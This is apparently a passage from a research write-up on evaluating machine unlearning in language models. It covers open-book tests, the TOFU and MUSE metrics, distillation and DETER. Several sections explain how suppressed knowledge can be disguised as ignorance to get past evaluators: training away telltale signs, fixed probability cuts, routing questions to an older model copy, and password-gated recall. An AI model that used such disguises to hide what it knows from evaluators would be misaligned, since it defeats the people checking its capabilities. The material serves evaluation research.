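O'Brien and colleagues built their open-book test from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 four-option questions from these abstracts. Each question had to make sense on its own, so they could ask it both with and without the abstract in the prompt. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. To limit shortcuts, they specified which letter should be correct and asked Claude not to make the correct option the longest.

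The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, with or without latent adversarial training. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score is at most 1.6 points, so even fairly small differences between models would be unlikely to result from chance.

The filtered models lacked certain facts, but they had learned to read from the rest of their training data, which included much ordinary science. Once the abstract supplied the missing fact, they only had to match it to one of the options. Circuit breaking, by contrast, acts on text such as an abstract about a dangerous virus, so the later layers receive a distorted version of the answer even though it is in the prompt.

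Failing the open-book test is therefore strong evidence that someone altered the model, provided it can answer similar questions on other subjects. But O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking also stopped the *filtered* models from using the abstracts. Those models had never learned most of the biology, so an evaluator who sees this failure still can't tell whether the model has any hidden facts.

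Retraining a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every safeguard the team tested. This suggests that circuit breaking had blocked but not destroyed the model's ability to use such text. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the main retraining attack used papers from the same collection as the abstracts, so the models may have learned some of the answers during retraining.

### Running an open-book test

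An unaltered model can also fail open-book questions, since a small model may struggle with long passages and some questions require more than finding a sentence. O'Brien and colleagues asked Claude for challenging, PhD-level questions that needed solid background knowledge, which conflicts with their aim of making the answers trivial to find. The filtered models did well anyway, but a model with less general knowledge of biology might not.

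The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing short passages about invented things. One passage might state that a made-up virus was first isolated in Oslo, and another, in nearly the same words, that a made-up mineral was first found there. Neither fact can be in the training data, so the model has to get both answers from the passages. If it answers 27 of 30 questions about minerals correctly but only 12 of 30 about viruses, the 50-point gap is nearly five standard errors. Reading out a stated fact is so easy that this test can give a clear result with far fewer questions than a few-shot test.

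If a passage describes a real virus, the evaluator can also replace the city of discovery with a false one and ask where the virus was discovered according to the passage. A model that reads normally will give the false city. If it repeatedly gives the true one instead, it must be drawing on its own knowledge, because a model that never learned the fact would not favor the true answer. The evaluator should use facts that are hard to guess and keep the false passages harmless.

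Refusals should be counted separately, because a model that declines to discuss the virus passage may still be able to read it. Asking for only a letter, as in the tests of refused questions, should reduce refusals.

### What the open-book test misses

A model trained only to refuse may cooperate when the answer is in the prompt, because repeating text the user supplied looks harmless. It would then do as well as the filtered models even if it knew a lot of virology. The test can also miss suppression that blocks recall but still lets the model use information in the prompt.

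O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking with and without latent adversarial training, but not RMU or NPO. There is some reason to expect RMU models to fail as well, since RMU also distorts the hidden state on forget-set text, and a single forgotten term can disrupt the answer to an otherwise harmless question. NPO results are harder to predict. If Kaleem's NPO models learned to avoid naming cities in general, they might avoid naming a city even when it appears in the prompt. But a model trained to forget particular sentences might still read the same fact from a new sentence. Before taking a pass as evidence that a model wasn't trained with one of these methods, an evaluator should try the test on models known to have been trained with that method.

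Developers may also want a model to keep this ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use biology out of its training data and give trusted users a version connected to a database of that material. That version would have to read the database well to be useful, so it would pass the open-book test. The unfiltered model, which had learned much of the biology and did not suppress it, would also pass.

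## Whether suppression can be made to look like ignorance

Unlearning researchers usually want suppressed knowledge to look absent. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the ultimate goal as a model that nobody can distinguish from one trained only on the retain set. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) treats this as the common definition, and tests whether unlearning meets it by trying to tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw.

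Existing methods can partly make suppression look like ignorance. A developer can remove most individual signs of suppression by training against them, and in one controlled study a model with all its knowledge intact sometimes passed as ignorant on every check that relied on prompts alone. Conversely, a developer can suppress a topic that a model hardly knew, so that the model shows signs of suppression despite having little knowledge of the topic.

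### Scoring the imitation

TOFU's measure starts from the *truth ratio*, which compares wrong answers with the right one:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\text{wrong answer}_i)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded right answer})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

Length is the number of tokens in each answer. A ratio below 1 means the model favours the right answer. The formula uses a reworded right answer because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording.

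Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every forget-set question, once for the unlearned model and once for a model trained only on the retain set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the widest gap between the two distributions:

$$D=\max_{r}\,\bigl|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r)-F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\bigr|$$

where *F*(*r*) is the share of questions with a ratio of at most *r*. The p-value of this gap is the *forget quality*. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still interprets a high value as successful mimicry of a model trained without the data.

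The four methods in the original 2024 paper did badly. None reached a p-value of 0.05 when forgetting 1% of the authors, and with larger forget sets the models that scored well had become unusable. NPO with a retain loss passed later that year, even with 10% of the authors removed. In 2026, Yang and Yeung instead measured how far a model's output probabilities on TOFU diverged from those of the official retrained model, where 0 means identical. A method that trains the model's predictions for the forgotten answers back towards those of the base model scored about 0.1, while gradient ascent and NPO scored 0.7 to 1.2.

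A high forget quality is weaker evidence than it seems. With the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, the maximum gap between the two distributions can reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 400 questions, it can reach about 10 points. The test also pools the questions, so an unlearned model could pass even if it favours the right answers for different authors than the retrained model does. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result also depends strongly on whether the evaluator scores the original answers or paraphrases.

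Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, measure imitation on longer texts, namely news articles and the Harry Potter books. They score how familiar each text looks to the model, using the probabilities of its least likely tokens. They then calculate how well this score separates forgotten texts from similar texts the model never saw, as an AUROC, and compare the result with the retrained model's:

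$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{retrained}}}\times 100\%$$

A negative value means that the forgotten texts still look familiar to the model. A positive value means over-suppression, because the forgotten texts look less familiar than texts the model was never trained on. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%.

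In 2024, NPO with one kind of retain loss scored 105.8% on the news articles. Since the retrained model's AUROC was 0.47, this score corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97, meaning that the forgotten article looked less familiar than the unseen one in about 97% of pairs. With another kind of retain loss, NPO scored −95.8%, almost as bad as no unlearning at all. Gradient ascent scored 5.2%, narrowly missing the target, but it left the model unable to answer any questions about the articles it was supposed to retain.

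*GROM* (2026) reports −0.22% on the same benchmark, which is almost perfect. The method changes the weights in a single step, without further training, to lower the scores of particular tokens. It edits only the last four layers, so the earlier layers still process the forgotten texts exactly as before, and whatever they encoded about those texts is still in the model.

A second measure suggests that the imitation is less complete. When the *GROM* model continued passages it was meant to forget, its text overlapped with the originals by 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, down from 99.56 before unlearning. Lee and colleagues report a similar starting score, 99.8, for the Harry Potter books, and their model retrained without the books scored 14.3. A model that was not trained on a passage will still predict some of its ordinary phrases, so 2.4 looks too low for ignorance.

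### When a sign becomes a target

Once developers train or choose models by some measure, a good score on it is weaker evidence of anything else. Yang and Yeung show this for unlearning, where developers usually choose the model whose output probabilities are closest to a retrained model's on the wordings used in training. They compared this method with their own, stricter test in the 15 runs where that test accepted at least one model. On new wordings of questions about the forgotten facts, the models chosen the usual way were 5.17 nats away from the retrained model. Those chosen by the stricter test were 0.80 nats away, within the normal variation between retrainings.

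Part of that success follows by definition, as they acknowledge, because the stricter test selects models that are close to the retrained model on those new wordings. The models it selected also matched the retrained model less well on the training wordings, with a divergence of 3.6 compared with 1.6. Models selected by each measure looked ignorant mainly by that measure.

Incoherent answers, scores below chance and stock refusals are signs of suppression that a developer can easily remove. The developer can train the model on fluent replacement answers, stop unlearning when the test score reaches a plausible level, and replace stock refusals with the model's own replies to questions about things that don't exist. In each case, the developer can measure the sign on a sample of answers and knows roughly how an ignorant model would answer. A wrong guess about that creates a new sign. DF-MCQ,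 for example, makes the multiple-choice options more evenly probable than ignorance does.

It is much harder to make a model look ignorant no matter how someone asks. A single question has 200 versions if it can be asked in five wordings, five languages and four formats, with or without background text. Training on a few of these versions carries over only partly to the rest. Yang and Yeung found that methods that edit the weights directly, rather than train on particular answers, spread the forgetting more evenly over new wordings but did more damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep.

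It is also hard to make a model's knowledge of neighbouring facts look right, because a developer doesn't know how much a model that never read the virology papers would know about vaccines. The only sure way to find out is to train a model on data without those papers, and a developer who had done that could release that model instead of suppressing the knowledge in another.

The evaluator has an advantage because the developer has to suppress the answer under every version of a question, so the evaluator needs to find only one version that still elicits it. If suppression holds for 95% of the ways of asking, an evaluator who tries 60 of them at random will fail to find an exception only about 5% of the time.

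### A suppressed model that passes

Yang and Yeung cut the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount in some models, which kept all their knowledge. These models still passed the one-sided screening test in 28 of 45 runs, on question wordings that the researchers had set aside for the test and used only once.

They then also required the loss on the forgotten facts to match a retrained model's, within the normal variation between retrainings. Most of the remaining models failed this check. But in 12 of the 45 runs, the model passed every check that needed only prompts and token probabilities.

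The 12 successes were luck, since the same fixed cut happened to leave those answers about as improbable as ignorance would. A developer who adjusted the cut to each model would probably do better, but the study did not try this. The 27% success rate also can't be taken as general, because the 45 runs cover only five model families, and two of them, Qwen and OLMo, account for most of the successes. Retrained Qwen models also vary the most, which made the check most lenient for them. Brief retraining would expose a model that hides its knowledge this way, because it relearns the hidden facts almost at once, but an outsider can't retrain it.

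Sending questions about a forgotten subject to an older copy of the model was a less successful disguise. The screen flagged it in 35 of 45 runs, even though the older copy did not know the answers. Control questions about other subjects went to the newer model, whose predictions about unfamiliar facts had shifted during training, and the screen detected the difference between the two models' predictions. Sending every unfamiliar name to the older copy would probably remove that difference.

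Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem, because models that really lack the knowledge can fail them too. Yang and Yeung first combined the screen with fixed limits on damage to retained facts and on how far a model drifted when they retaught it the forgotten facts. Only 1 of the 45 retrained models passed, although these models were the standard the test was supposed to recognise.

### What a finite set of questions can show

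Yang and Yeung argue that no finite set of questions can certify that knowledge is absent. For any list of questions, however long, someone could build a model that gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, as a model that never learned the material, but uses its full knowledge on everything else. No rule that uses only the results from that list could tell the two models apart.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and the evaluator's position improves if any of them fails:

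- The evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs. Access to the weights, or permission to retrain the model, could reveal the difference.
- The model could have been built in any way at all. An evaluator who knows how the developer trained it can rule out many disguises. Yang and Yeung recommend their own test only for models made by ordinary methods, without any attempt to beat it.
- The questions are fixed in advance. They leave open what an evaluator could establish by choosing questions at random or in response to earlier answers.

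Random questions can support a weaker conclusion, that few questions of the same kind would reveal hidden knowledge. Suppose a share *s* of all possible questions on a topic would reveal it. The probability that *n* random questions all fail to do so is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 3/*n*. If 300 random questions reveal nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such questions would. This works only if the developer couldn't train on the questions, so the evaluator should keep them secret and write new ones for each test. The result also doesn't apply to other kinds of questions. A model that reveals the knowledge only after a long password would pass, because ordinary questions don't contain the password.

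### Training a fresh model on the outputs

In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. They often do this to make a large model cheaper to run. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a 2025 paper by Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and others, used it to separate a model's outputs from the knowledge it contains.

The researchers began with a teacher that had never learned a topic and trained two students to imitate it. One student started as a model with knowledge of the topic, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the teacher's outputs almost exactly. When the researchers trained them on the topic, the first student recovered the knowledge quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the teacher did. Two models can therefore behave almost identically but differ greatly in how much knowledge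 they contain, even when nobody designed either one to mislead testers.

The same approach can make unlearning more durable. If the teacher is an unlearned model and the student starts from random weights, the student copies the teacher's behaviour without receiving the weights that held the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues call this work a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining. They tested their own, much larger filtered models with up to 10,000 steps.

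A distilled student should count as never having learned the facts if the teacher's outputs did not contain them, but this is hard to guarantee. A teacher that has undergone unlearning may still give a fact in some wordings or in another language, and a student trained on those outputs will learn it. The teacher's probabilities can also reveal the fact indirectly. If the teacher consistently makes the right answer less likely than the wrong ones, the student will learn to do the same.

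The student may also copy harmless signs. If the teacher writes nonsense about biology, the student will too, even if it has no knowledge of the subject. An evaluator would be right to conclude that someone had suppressed the topic at some stage, but the suppressed knowledge would be in the teacher.

### Suppressing a topic the model never learned

Developers have good reasons to add suppression to a model whose training data they have already filtered. Circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using dangerous text in the prompt and made them more resistant to direct manipulation of their hidden states. O'Brien and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. If developers follow that advice, more models will show signs of suppression on topics they barely know.

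Suppose that 60 of 100 models know a topic and that developers filtered it out of the training data for the other 40, then applied suppression to half of each group. Signs of suppression would appear in 30 models that know the topic and 20 that don't. An evaluator who finds such signs in one of these models should still put the probability that the model knows the topic at 60%, the same as before the test.

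DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's method, combines the two treatments from the start of pretraining. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens in the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, which adds only about 2% to the computation. The model is therefore trained on medical text, but only in steps that make that text less probable.

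They compared DETER with filtering alone and with RMU applied to a filtered model. The table gives the results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much higher each model's loss on correct answers was than the unfiltered model's, in nats per token. The last column shows how much medical text it took to retrain each model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model, as a multiple of the amount for the document-filtered model.

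| Treatment | Medical answers | Biology answers | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 1.0 |
| Filtering words and phrases | +3.04 | +1.01 | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 1.5 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 20.4 |

Compared with the document-filtered model, DETER made each token of a correct medical answer about 17 times less probable, and RMU made it about 30 times less probable. An evaluator who used the document-filtered model as a reference would find clear over-suppression in both. Compared with the phrase-filtered model, DETER made each token only about three times less probable, which is much easier to mistake for ordinary ignorance.

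Retraining suggests that there was little suppressed knowledge behind these signs. In the 521-million-parameter models, RMU had raised the loss on correct medical answers to 5.35 nats above the unfiltered model's. The models were then retrained on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. This reduced the RMU model's excess loss to 1.63 nats, almost the same as the filtered model's 1.54. Retraining had removed the suppression and left the RMU model with about as little knowledge as one that was only filtered. The DETER model's excess loss was still 2.32 nats. If that model had been suppressing correct answers, its excess loss should have fallen below the filtered model's.

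DETER's resistance is also modest in absolute terms. Retraining the largest model took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about 0.01% of the amount used in its pretraining. Some of that retraining may only have undone the suppression, since DETER started from a much higher loss on medical text.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried training objectives that imitate ignorance more closely. One pulled the model's predictions on medical text towards those of a small model trained on filtered data, and another towards those of an early version of the model itself. In tests on their smallest models, none of these objectives made retraining as difficult as gradient ascent did for the same loss of general ability. A developer mainly worried about retraining therefore has a reason to choose gradient ascent, even though it makes the tampering easier to see.

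A stronger sign of suppression doesn't reliably mean that the suppression is more durable, either. In one comparison, Glarou and Jaggi varied whether ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each change to the weights. When the averages were shared, the model's loss on medical text was 25.2 nats per token higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 higher when they were separate. But most of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, and the model trained with shared averages needed less medical text to catch up with the unfiltered one.
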